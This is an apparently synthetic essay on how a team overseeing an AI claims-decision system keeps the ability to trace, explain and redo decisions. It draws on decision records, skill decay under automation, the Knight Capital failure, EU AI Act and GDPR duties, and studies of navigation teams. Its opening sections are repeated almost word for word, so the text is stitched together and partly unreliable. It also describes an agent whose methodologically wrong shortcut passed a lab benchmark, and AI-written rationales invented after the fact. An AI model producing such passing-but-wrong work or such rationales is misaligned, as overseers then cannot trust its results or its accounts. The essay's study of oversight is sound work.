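# Which members of a team must keep the ability to reconstruct AI-driven decisions

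## What it means to reconstruct an AI-driven decision

Insurers, banks, hospitals and public agencies now let AI systems make or draft decisions that their staff used to make one at a time. A small team usually stays responsible for the system, and eventually a customer complains about a decision or an auditor samples one. To respond, the team has to reconstruct the decision, which means working out from the records how the AI reached it and whether it was right.

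A team may be asked to explain a decision years after it was made. The estate of Gene Lokken sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023 over care denials and an algorithm called nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that nearly three years later, the case had forced the company to turn over internal information.

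### Trace, explain, redo

An AI-driven decision can be reconstructed at three depths. A hypothetical insurance claim shows how much they differ. A policyholder reports that a leaking pipe ruined a kitchen floor and asks for €4,200. The insurer's AI reads the claim form, the photographs and a plumber's report, and rejects the claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks. Six weeks later, the policyholder complains.

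*Tracing* the decision means establishing what happened. A reviewer collects the files the AI received, the policy wording in force that day, the model version, any databases the AI searched, the refusal letter and the name of whoever approved it. She then knows the sequence of events but has not yet judged whether the refusal was fair.

To *explain* the decision is to show why it came out as it did and whether that was justified. The reviewer suspects that the words "old corrosion" in the plumber's report caused the refusal. She runs the same model on the same file several times without those words, and it approves the claim, which more or less settles the cause. She then reads the exclusion, which covers only leaks the policyholder could have noticed. This pipe ran behind a fixed panel, so the refusal was wrong. Cause and justification are easy to confuse. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes,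 2026) follows earlier legal and technical writing in separating them. An explanation describes how a decision arose, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable.

To *redo* the decision is to make it again without the AI. Someone reads the claim file and the policy, without seeing the AI's answer, and decides whether to pay and how much. Running the model a second time does not count. If the person reaches a different result, that does not by itself prove the AI wrong, since two competent claims handlers can disagree about the same claim.

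The terminology is not yet settled. *DNative-Twin* (2026), which proposes replaying agents' decisions in a simulated copy of their environment, uses "decision reconstructability" for the ability to recover the path to a decision. This covers tracing and much of explaining, but a team could have it in full and still be unable to make the decisions itself if the AI were switched off.

### Monitoring, approving and asking the AI

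Teams that oversee an AI already do several things that look like reconstruction, including live monitoring. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a fieldwork report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish auditing after the fact from monitoring, which means watching an AI agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools) while there is still time to stop it. A reviewer watching a dashboard may notice that refusals have doubled since the morning without knowing why a particular policyholder was refused.

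A person can approve an AI's output without being able to reconstruct how the AI reached it. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and the scientists' benchmark marked it correct. The lead researcher saw that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when the team went back over the procedure. Somebody who approves refusal letters all day is likewise checking outcomes, and can approve a correct refusal that was reached by a method that will fail on the next claim.

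An AI's own account of its decision is always available and usually fluent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade securities, treats such an account as a claim to test against the records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes re-evaluating a decision on its recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards.

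### The decision record

All three depths depend on the decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, outputs, tool actions and human approvals for one decision. Each depth requires different information from it.

| Depth | What the record must hold | For the kitchen claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Every input with its source and time; model version; tool requests and responses; anything the AI carried over from earlier cases; outputs; approvals and overrides | Claim form, photographs, plumber's report, database searches, refusal letter, approver's name |
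| Explain | The rule and how the AI applied it; the exact prompt and settings; continued access to the same model version | The exclusion clause, the link to the plumber's words, the means to run the file again |
| Redo | The original evidence in a form a person can use; the rule as it stood that day; a note of which steps rest on judgment | The photographs themselves, the full policy wording, repair prices at that date |

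The first row is long because an agent can go wrong in many places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight questions that a reviewer should be able to answer afterwards: why the agent acted, from which source, with which model, memory, permission and tool, who approved, and what changed as a result. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for much the same logs in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which focuses on accidents. They say that the runtime settings and access to the model itself are useful mainly for rerunning an incident. An insurer that rents its model may find access to it the hardest item to keep, because vendors update and withdraw models on their own schedule.

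Even with the same model, a re-run is weaker evidence than it appears. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Ren et al., 2026) reports that leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time across a set of finance tasks. That range needs careful reading because it measures agreement between recorded decisions, and the software recorded a default label whenever it could not read the model's answer. Still, one re-run of the kitchen claim would prove little, which is why the reviewer ran it several times.

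Teams tend to forget the redo row, I would guess because nobody notices it is missing until the AI is gone. If the system stores only its own summary of the photographs, a person can still trace the refusal but cannot make the decision again.

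## What it means to reconstruct an AI-driven decision

Insurers, banks, hospitals and public agencies now let AI systems make or draft decisions that their staff used to make. A small team usually stays responsible for the system. Eventually a customer complains about a decision or an auditor samples it, and the team has to reconstruct it, which means working out from the records how the AI reached the decision and whether it was right.

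A team may have to reconstruct a decision years after it was made. The estate of Gene Lokken sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023 over care denials and an algorithm called nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that nearly three years later, the case had forced the company to turn over internal information.

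### Trace, explain, redo

A team can reconstruct an AI-driven decision at three depths, and a hypothetical insurance claim shows how much they differ. A policyholder claims €4,200 for a kitchen floor ruined by a leaking pipe. The insurer's AI reads the claim form, the photographs and a plumber's report, and rejects the claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks. Six weeks later, she complains.

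*Tracing* the decision means establishing what happened. A reviewer retrieves the files the AI received, the policy wording in force that day, the model version, any databases the AI searched, the refusal letter and the name of whoever approved it. The reviewer then knows the sequence of events but has not yet judged whether the refusal was fair.

To *explain* the decision is to show why it came out as it did and whether that was justified. The reviewer suspects that the words "old corrosion" in the plumber's report caused the refusal. He runs the same model on the same file without those words, several times, and it approves the claim. This largely establishes the cause. He then reads the exclusion and finds that it covers only leaks the policyholder could have noticed. This pipe ran behind a fixed panel, so the refusal was wrong. These two tasks are easy to confuse. Following earlier legal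 and technical writing, *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision arose, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable.

*Redoing* the decision means making it again without the AI. Someone reads the claim file and the policy without looking at the AI's answer, then decides whether to pay and how much. Running the model again does not count. A different result from the person does not by itself prove that the AI was wrong, since two competent claims handlers can disagree about the same claim.

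Researchers have not settled on terms for these abilities. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a proposal for replaying agents' decisions in a simulated copy of their environment, uses "decision reconstructability" for the ability to recover the path to a decision. This covers tracing and much of explaining, but a team could have it in full and still be unable to manage when the AI goes down.

### Monitoring, approving and asking the AI

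Teams that oversee an AI already do several things that resemble reconstruction, including live monitoring. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a fieldwork report from the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes live monitoring from auditing after the fact. In the report, monitoring means watching an AI agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools) while there is still time to stop it. A reviewer watching a dashboard may notice that refusals have doubled since the morning without knowing why a particular policyholder was refused.

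Someone can approve an AI's outputs without being able to reconstruct how it produced them. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The lead researcher saw that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when the team reviewed the procedure. Someone who approves refusal letters all day is likewise checking little more than the outcome, which can be right even when the method behind it will fail on the next claim.

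The AI's own account of a decision is always available and usually fluent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade securities, treats such an account as a claim to test against the records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes re-evaluating a decision on its recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards.

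### The decision record

The decision record consists of the stored inputs, model version, outputs, tool actions and human approvals for one decision. All three depths depend on this record, but each requires different things from it.

| Depth | What the record must hold | For the kitchen claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Every input with its source and time; model version; tool requests and responses; anything the AI carried over from earlier cases; outputs; approvals and overrides | Claim form, photographs, plumber's report, database searches, refusal letter, approver's name |
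| Explain | The rule and how the AI applied it; the exact prompt and settings; continued access to the same model version | The exclusion clause, the link to the plumber's words, the means to run the file again |
| Redo | The original evidence in a form a person can use; the rule as it stood that day; a note of which steps rest on judgment | The photographs themselves, the full policy wording, repair prices at that date |

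The list for tracing is long because an agent can go wrong in many places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reduces it to eight questions that a reviewer should be able to answer afterwards: why the agent acted, from which source, with which model, memory, permission and tool, who approved, and what changed as a result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which focuses on accidents, calls for much the same logs. It describes runtime settings and access to the model itself as useful mainly for rerunning an incident. An insurer that rents its model may find access to the model the hardest thing to keep, because vendors update hosted models on their own schedule.

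Even with the same model, a re-run is weaker evidence than it appears. Ren and colleagues report that leading models were only 50 to 96 percent repeatable on identical inputs across a set of finance tasks. That range needs some care because its source, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), describes its measurements as agreement between recorded decisions, and its software filled in a default label whenever it could not extract the model's answer. Whatever the exact range, one re-run of the kitchen claim would prove little, so the reviewer ran it several times.

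The material needed to redo a decision is easy to neglect because nobody notices when it is missing while the AI is running. If the system stores only its summary of the photographs, a reviewer can trace the refusal, but nobody can make the decision again.

Two studies found that real records often fall short of this standard. Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in the trading studies they reviewed: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from each order to its intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. Those are mostly research prototypes, so a regulated firm may well do better. Brandes examined records closer to daily practice, 25 statements that online platforms submitted to the EU's public database to explain why they had restricted a piece of content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why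 the content fell under the rule the platform cited, so an outside reader could trace those decisions to some extent but could not explain them. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding.

A complete record can also be false. Brandes built software checks for missing or contradictory entries, then wrote a false record that passed all of them. To catch such a record, a reviewer needs outside evidence, such as the cited documents or a second record that the decider does not control. Timing matters for the same reason, since a reader cannot tell whether reasons written down weeks later are accurate or a rationalisation. A record can be good even if the decision it documents was wrong. The record of the kitchen refusal was valuable because it let the reviewer find the error.

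Records also have to be kept until someone needs them. The EU's AI Act, as Ren and colleagues summarise it, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and the logs to be kept for at least six months. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance authority, also covers record-keeping, explainability and human oversight in its opinion on insurers' use of AI. Six months would be long enough for the kitchen complaint, but not for a dispute on the timescale of the UnitedHealth suit.

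### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A record is useful only if someone can understand it, and automation tends to reduce the number of people who can. The classic argument for this is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits.

The argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

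Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine gradually becomes more like a beginner. Bainbridge makes the same point about knowledge, which matters more than manual skill for insurance claims. People readily recall only what they use often, and they develop working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice.

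People have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more than ordinary skill, and they are short of practice because of the automation. Nobody notices this at first, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators. Bainbridge reports a concern that the systems of her day relied on skills that nobody could expect later generations to have.

Bainbridge (1983) also doubts that people can check the machine's work as it goes along. Nobody can pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, and operators who are made to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also expected to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. Unless the computer works by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, an operator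 who disagrees with it cannot reconstruct its decisions to find the point of disagreement. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper applies only partly to a claims office. Its argument is built on scattered studies, with no data to support the worry about later generations. Much of it also concerns decisions made under time pressure. Bainbridge's operators had seconds or minutes, and she grants at the end that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A reviewer who reconstructs a six-week-old refusal can spend an afternoon on it. The points about flagging attention therefore matter less here, but the points about skill and knowledge still apply in full, because extra time doesn't help someone who never learned what a gradual leak looks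 like. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, gives a similar example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The concern there is when the lawyer loses the feel for what a contract has left out.

### A team of eight

As an invented example, suppose the insurer behind the kitchen claim has a team of eight overseeing an AI that decides 2,000 claims a day. The team has a lead, two experts who used to decide claims by hand, three reviewers who joined after the AI took over, a data engineer and a compliance officer. A claim takes 30 minutes by hand, so one person can decide 16 in an eight-hour day. If the AI stopped and all eight could take over, they would decide 128 claims a day, about 6 percent of the total. Deciding all 2,000 would take 125 people.

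The reviewers are like Bainbridge's later generation of operators, who can't be expected to have the skills that earlier operators gained by doing the work manually. The experts have those skills but face skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. They could probably redo the kitchen claim today, but this becomes a little less certain with each year they spend watching the AI.

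None of the eight knows everything that led to a refusal. The engineer can find out exactly what the model received but may not know whether the exclusion applied, while an expert who knows the exclusion may never have opened a log. Researchers who study distributed cognition would expect this. In their view, thinking is spread across a team and its instruments, so knowledge lies in how these are arranged as well as in individual heads. A team might then be able to reconstruct a decision that none of its members could reconstruct alone, and might lose that ability when one person leaves.

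The usual protection against such a loss is redundancy, which means having more than one person or part able to do the same job so that one failure does not stop it. Redundancy costs money, since each additional person who stays in practice spends hours on claims that the AI would have decided in moments. Additional people also add less protection if they all have the same weakness, as when both experts have been away from manual work for the same five years. Must all eight team members be able to reconstruct a refused claim, or only some of them, and which ones?

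## Deciding which decisions must be reconstructible, how deeply and how fast

How many of the eight team members must be able to reconstruct a claim depends on how much harm a wrong decision can do before anyone examines it. A lead setting up such a team should therefore consider the decisions before the people.

The lead begins by sorting the AI's decisions into classes. For each class, she asks how fast harm grows while an error continues, whether the insurer can undo the harm, and who may demand an account of the decision. She uses the answers to set a depth of reconstruction (trace, explain or redo) and a deadline for it.

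### Sorting decisions into classes

A class should group decisions by their consequences, which may not match how the software handles them. The insurer's AI runs the same model on all 2,000 daily claims, but policyholders who are paid in full seldom ask why, while those who are refused may complain and later sue.

People who ask for an account of a decision want different things. An incident responder, the person on duty when something goes wrong, needs to know what the system is doing and how to stop it. A trace is enough for that, but the responder needs it within minutes or hours. A customer who has been refused wants a reason and usually a fresh decision, so someone must be able to explain the refusal and decide the case again. Regulators tend to ask about patterns, so someone must explain the same kind of refusal across hundreds of files. A court may want all of this years later, after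 much of the team has left.

The insurer can repair some errors by paying late, with interest, but it cannot undo an overnight flood in a house where the AI refused an emergency plumber. When a single decision can do more damage than the insurer is willing to bear, reconstruction comes too late to help, so a person has to make or check the decision before it takes effect.

For the invented insurer, the result might look like this:

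| Class | How harm grows | Can the insurer undo it? | Who asks | Depth and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments up to €200 | Slowly, through small overpayments | Rarely worth the effort | Auditor | Trace, within a month |
| Refusals | By €42,000 a day in the failure worked out below | Mostly, by paying late | Policyholder, regulator, court | Explain and redo: 12 days to stop a repeated error, four weeks to answer a complaint |
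| Emergency repairs | By perhaps €500 an hour for each house | No | Policyholder, on the phone | Redo, within two hours |
| Payments above €50,000 | All at once | With difficulty, once the money has left | Auditor, regulator | Redo, before payment |

### The time budget

For an error that is still doing damage, the deadline follows from a simple inequality:

**detection + reaching the right person + understanding + acting < tolerable loss ÷ loss per minute**

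If an error costs a fixed amount per hour, dividing the tolerable loss by that rate gives the time available to stop it, and all four steps have to fit within that time. In the emergency class, a tolerable loss of €1,000 at €500 an hour leaves two hours. If the policyholder takes 30 minutes to get through and the operator takes another 45 to find someone with authority to overrule the AI, that person has 45 minutes to read the file and send a plumber.

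The lead should enter slow times for each step, since a budget based on average times will fail on a bad day. It is easy to underestimate how long it takes to reach the right person, which took hours in the British air traffic control failure of August 2023. She should count harm to policyholders as well as to the insurer. If losses speed up as an error spreads, it is safer to use the highest plausible rate.

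### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its automated order router flooded the market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. The router followed fixed rules and used no AI, but few automation failures have such a detailed public record. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

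The trouble began when a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying the flag activated it there. Knight had since moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. Power Peg therefore kept sending orders. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

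Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. That rate is an average, because Knight realised the loss on the positions it had accumulated, and the SEC gives no minute-by-minute figures. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had continued operating. If a loss of that size was tolerable, Knight had about 44 seconds to complete all four steps at the average rate.

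Knight's own limit implies an even shorter time. The stray positions piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and sold short. At an average of $148 million a minute, it would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second.

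Staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand what was happening. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the growth came from. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when volume was high. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team acted on an explanation before it had a trace and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. A count of outgoing orders by server would probably have led the team to the eighth.

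The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such guidance, a responder would have needed to understand only that the router was sending orders nobody had placed, and could have found out why after turning it off. Even this would have been too slow for a budget of 44 seconds, so decisions this fast need an automatic limit that stops the system. People who can reconstruct the system's decisions are still essential, but they start after the stop and must finish before anyone switches the system back on.

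Knight also had a chance to act before it had lost anything. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who read the first one and recognised Power Peg as a function Knight had stopped using nine years earlier would have had 89 minutes to find the missed server before the market opened at 9:30.

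Switching off the AI also has a downside, because the insurer would leave 1,872 claims a day undecided even with all eight people deciding claims by hand. The lead therefore has to settle in advance what evidence justifies a stop and who may order one. Otherwise, the person on duty will use up the available time looking for someone to ask.

### A refused claim

The kitchen claim is much less urgent. Suppose the insurer promises to answer complaints within four weeks. An expert needs about half an hour to redo the claim and perhaps an afternoon to explain the refusal, so for one claim almost any arrangement of the team would meet the deadline, even if the expert is on holiday when the complaint arrives.

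But the same mistake may affect other claims, which have their own budget. Suppose the AI refuses 200 claims a day and gets ten of them wrong because it treats "old corrosion" as proof of a gradual leak. If the average wrongly refused claim is also worth €4,200, the insurer withholds €42,000 a day that it owes. If the tolerable total is €500,000, the team has just under 12 days to find and stop the error. The kitchen complaint arrived after six weeks, by which time the total would be about €1.76 million. The error would not show up in the insurer's accounts, which record each wrongful refusal as money saved.

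The team therefore cannot rely on complaints to detect errors in this class. An expert working full time could redo 16 refusals a day. With one refusal in 20 wrong, a random sample of 16 has a 56 percent chance of including at least one error, and three days of sampling raise that to more than 90 percent. This assumes that the expert recognises every wrong refusal, and one error doesn't show a pattern. Still, about a week of sampling would probably reveal the problem with days to spare. The refusals class needs someone who can redo claims before anyone complains, which takes much more of an expert's time than answering complaints does.

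### What the law requires of the people involved

Some legal duties also apply however slowly harm grows. In the EU, the main ones come from the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, chiefly those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those built into regulated products under Annex I. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

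| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified a match. | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. | Same dates |
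| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected, on request. | General application date of 2 August 2026, but its present reach is uncertain |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where exceptions based on contract or consent allow such decisions, people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. | Applies since May 2018 |

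The later dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley says the Annex III duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards were delayed. Under the amendments, systems already on the market before the new dates stay outside the Act's high-risk regime until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

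It is harder to say when Article 86 starts to apply. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not in the postponed sections. But its right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The exemption for existing systems also refers to the whole Act. A bank that refuses a loan this month could argue that it does not yet owe an explanation, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

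A reform of the GDPR is also under way. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged.

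The kitchen refusal shows how uneven this coverage is. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims on a home policy, so none of the four AI Act articles in the table would apply. GDPR Article 22 might apply if nobody meaningfully reviewed the refusal and a court considered the loss of €4,200 significant enough. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that Article 22 is limited to solely automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers those in which a person took part.

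None of these rules specifies who in a team must understand a decision. Article 26 comes closest by listing the qualities an overseer needs, but it leaves the deployer to choose the people and judge their competence. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only to people who have the time, domain expertise, training and authority for it. Time matters a good deal for the insurer's three reviewers, who could have excellent training and still approve refusals too quickly to notice mistakes.

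The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the organisation, so the insurer could have its engineer and one of its experts write the explanation together. The article sets no deadline.

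GDPR Article 22 affects individuals more directly. The World Economic Forum piece notes that regulators don't accept a token human review and require a reviewer who knows enough to assess the whole case and has the power to change the outcome. If the insurer wants to say that a person decided the kitchen claim, the person who approved the refusal, not just an expert colleague, has to be able to explain it and probably to redo it.

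These rules also don't settle how many people must be competent or how they are to stay competent. The AI Act sets a number only for biometric identification, and two people who verify the same match may both miss the same error. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Under the amended text, they must take measures to support AI literacy but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A firm can therefore probably satisfy the literacy rule with a general course on AI, which would not teach anyone to judge a leaking pipe.

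### Which skills a team may let lapse

Keeping every skill alive would cancel much of the benefit of the AI. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies an accounting firm that could no longer perform one of its processes after replacing the software that automated it. The paper accepts that some skills should go, because practising an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. Nobody needs to worry that typing has replaced cursive writing, or that automatic gearboxes have replaced manual gear changes. Erosion is a problem, the paper argues, when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to take over if the automation fails.

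Accountability is a better criterion than use. After two years with the AI, no one on the insurer's team may have assessed a leak by hand, and the skill would look obsolete precisely because the AI had taken over the practice. Taken literally, though, the criterion would never release anything, since an insurer is accountable for every payment it makes. It becomes usable if the lead applies it to one class and one depth at a time. She can leave a class uncovered at a given depth if the answer to each of these questions is no:

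1. Could someone with a right to an answer demand one that requires this skill?
2. Could errors exceed the tolerable loss before a check that doesn't require the skill reveals them?
3. If the AI stopped, would the team have to make these decisions by hand before it came back?
4. Do people need practice on this class to handle another class that the team must cover?

The team can stop practising decisions to pay claims of up to €200, because the answer to all four questions is no. Policyholders who received their money have no reason to ask for a new decision, and an auditor can work from a trace. Suppose the AI makes 1,200 such payments a day, averaging €120, and begins to approve 60 a day that it should refuse. The insurer would lose €7,200 a day, or €432,000 in 60 days, so it would have two monthly comparisons of total payouts in which to catch the error before the loss reached €500,000.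 During an outage, the insurer could pay every claim of up to €200, which would cost €12,000 a day if the AI normally refuses 100 of them daily. New reviewers need to see many leaks before they can judge one, but the 200 daily refusals give them enough to practise on. The team should still store the records, which cost little.

Refusals fail the first question, whatever the amount. The team must go on being able to explain and redo them.

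A team that lets its knowledge of a component lapse should also remove the component. Knight had stopped using its Power Peg function but left it on its servers, where it could still run. The lead should also record which skills she has let the team drop and when, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that workers and managers may both fail to notice skills eroding. A class of decisions needs a new test whenever it changes. If the insurer raised the limit for small payments to €2,000 and the average rose to €900, the same 60 errors a day would cost €54,000 and the total would pass €500,000 in under ten days, well before the first monthly check.

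## Mapping who in the team understands what

The lead has decided that her team must be able to explain and redo refusals, so now she has to find out who can. Job titles give her only a first guess, since no member knows every step that leads to a refusal. Researchers have studied how people combine such partial knowledge on the bridges of large ships, where several people work out the ship's position together.

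### How a position passes through a navigation team

Edwin Hutchins, a psychologist and anthropologist, boarded a US Navy ship in 1980 to study the sailors who ran its steam plant. One day that November he watched from the navigation bridge instead, and he traces his book *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) to that day. On the open sea, one sailor can usually do the navigating. Near a harbour, the Navy wants a new position every few minutes, which is too much for one person, so a team of up to ten takes over.

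Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the routine. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks on the shore. They read each landmark's direction off a scale that follows the gyrocompass, a powered compass that points to true north. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter then draws a line on the chart for each number. The three lines form a small triangle, and the plotter assumes the ship is inside it. The team starts again about three minutes later.

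The team plots a third line to expose mistakes. Two lines that aren't parallel always cross at a point, so with only two, the position would look fine even if a bearing was bad. With three, a bad bearing usually makes the triangle larger, and the plotter notices.

For *Learning from Error* (1989), Seifert and Hutchins observed teams on several ships and found a surprisingly high error rate. The teams caught and corrected nearly all of the errors themselves, so anyone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected them. The paper reports no actual rates, so it is hard to say how much better these teams were than a differently organised one would have been, but its explanation for their success is still useful to anyone setting up a team.

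Sailors on a navigation team begin with the simplest work, such as taking bearings, and move up to jobs that process what others have gathered, so their careers follow the same path as the data. A plotter who receives an impossible bearing has taken bearings himself, so he can guess whether the bearing taker misread the scale or sighted the wrong tower. University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes that senior navigators can supervise the jobs below theirs and take them over when necessary.

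An exchange that Seifert and Hutchins recorded shows how this experience helps people catch errors. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour, someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor saw at once that a ship heading for that mark would not be back in time.

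Suppose the ship was 20 miles out and making 10 miles an hour. The trip home from there would take two of the four hours, leaving one hour to sail further west and one to come back. The ship could therefore go 10 more miles, to a point 30 miles from the harbour. The novice's mark would be at 40 miles, which the ship would reach at two o'clock with four hours still to sail. The experienced sailor could see that the novice had instead worked out how far from the harbour a ship can get in four hours. Someone who knew only the right answer could have rejected the mark, but would have had a harder time explaining the mistake.

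According to Seifert and Hutchins, the match between career path and data path is not necessary in such teams and does not appear to be intentional. An organisation could therefore easily destroy it without noticing.

### Four conditions for detecting an error

Seifert and Hutchins list four things a person needs to detect an error. They wrote about people watching each other work, but the list also applies to someone who opens a decision record six weeks later.

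| Condition | On the ship | For a refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the faulty work, or to some sign of it | The plotter hears the bearing and sees the triangle | The reviewer can open the photographs as well as the AI's summary of them |
| Knowledge of the process, or an expectation about the result | The plotter has taken bearings | The expert knows what a gradual leak looks like |
| Attention to the work while comparing it with that expectation | A busy plotter stops checking other people's numbers | The reviewer has enough time to read the file |
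| Perspective, which affects what a person notices | The plotter thinks about directions, the bearing taker about digits | The expert thinks about the pipe, the reviewer about the letter |

Perspective is the least obvious of the four. A bearing taker may treat a bearing as three digits to read off a scale. He knows what the number is for but has little reason to picture the direction it stands for, so he passes on readings he could have recognised as impossible. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing bearing takers the full circle of directions to help them catch such readings, but note that someone who knows what the number ought to be may start to see that number on the scale. A reviewer who reads the AI's refusal before looking at the photographs runs the same risk, so a person redoing a claim should not see the AI's answer first.

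Some ships add an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who watches the computation without taking part in it. The evaluator checks how the team works and whether its result fits the physical world. This leaves one fewer skilled navigator to do the computation, and Seifert and Hutchins say that an evaluator often catches an error later than someone doing the computation would. They know of no way to quantify the trade-off.

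The insurer's three reviewers have the position of evaluators, since they watch the AI's decisions and make none themselves, but they lack the qualification. An evaluator is a qualified practitioner who could do the computation, and the reviewers have never decided a claim by hand.

### A team that loses its compass

An AI outage would force the claims team to do the work that the AI normally does. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a navigation team in a similar position after an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass of a large ship as it was entering harbour.

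The loss turned a reading into a calculation. With a working gyrocompass, the bearing taker reads the true direction of a landmark straight off the scale. Without it, he can measure only the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow, and the team has to work out the rest:

**true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing**

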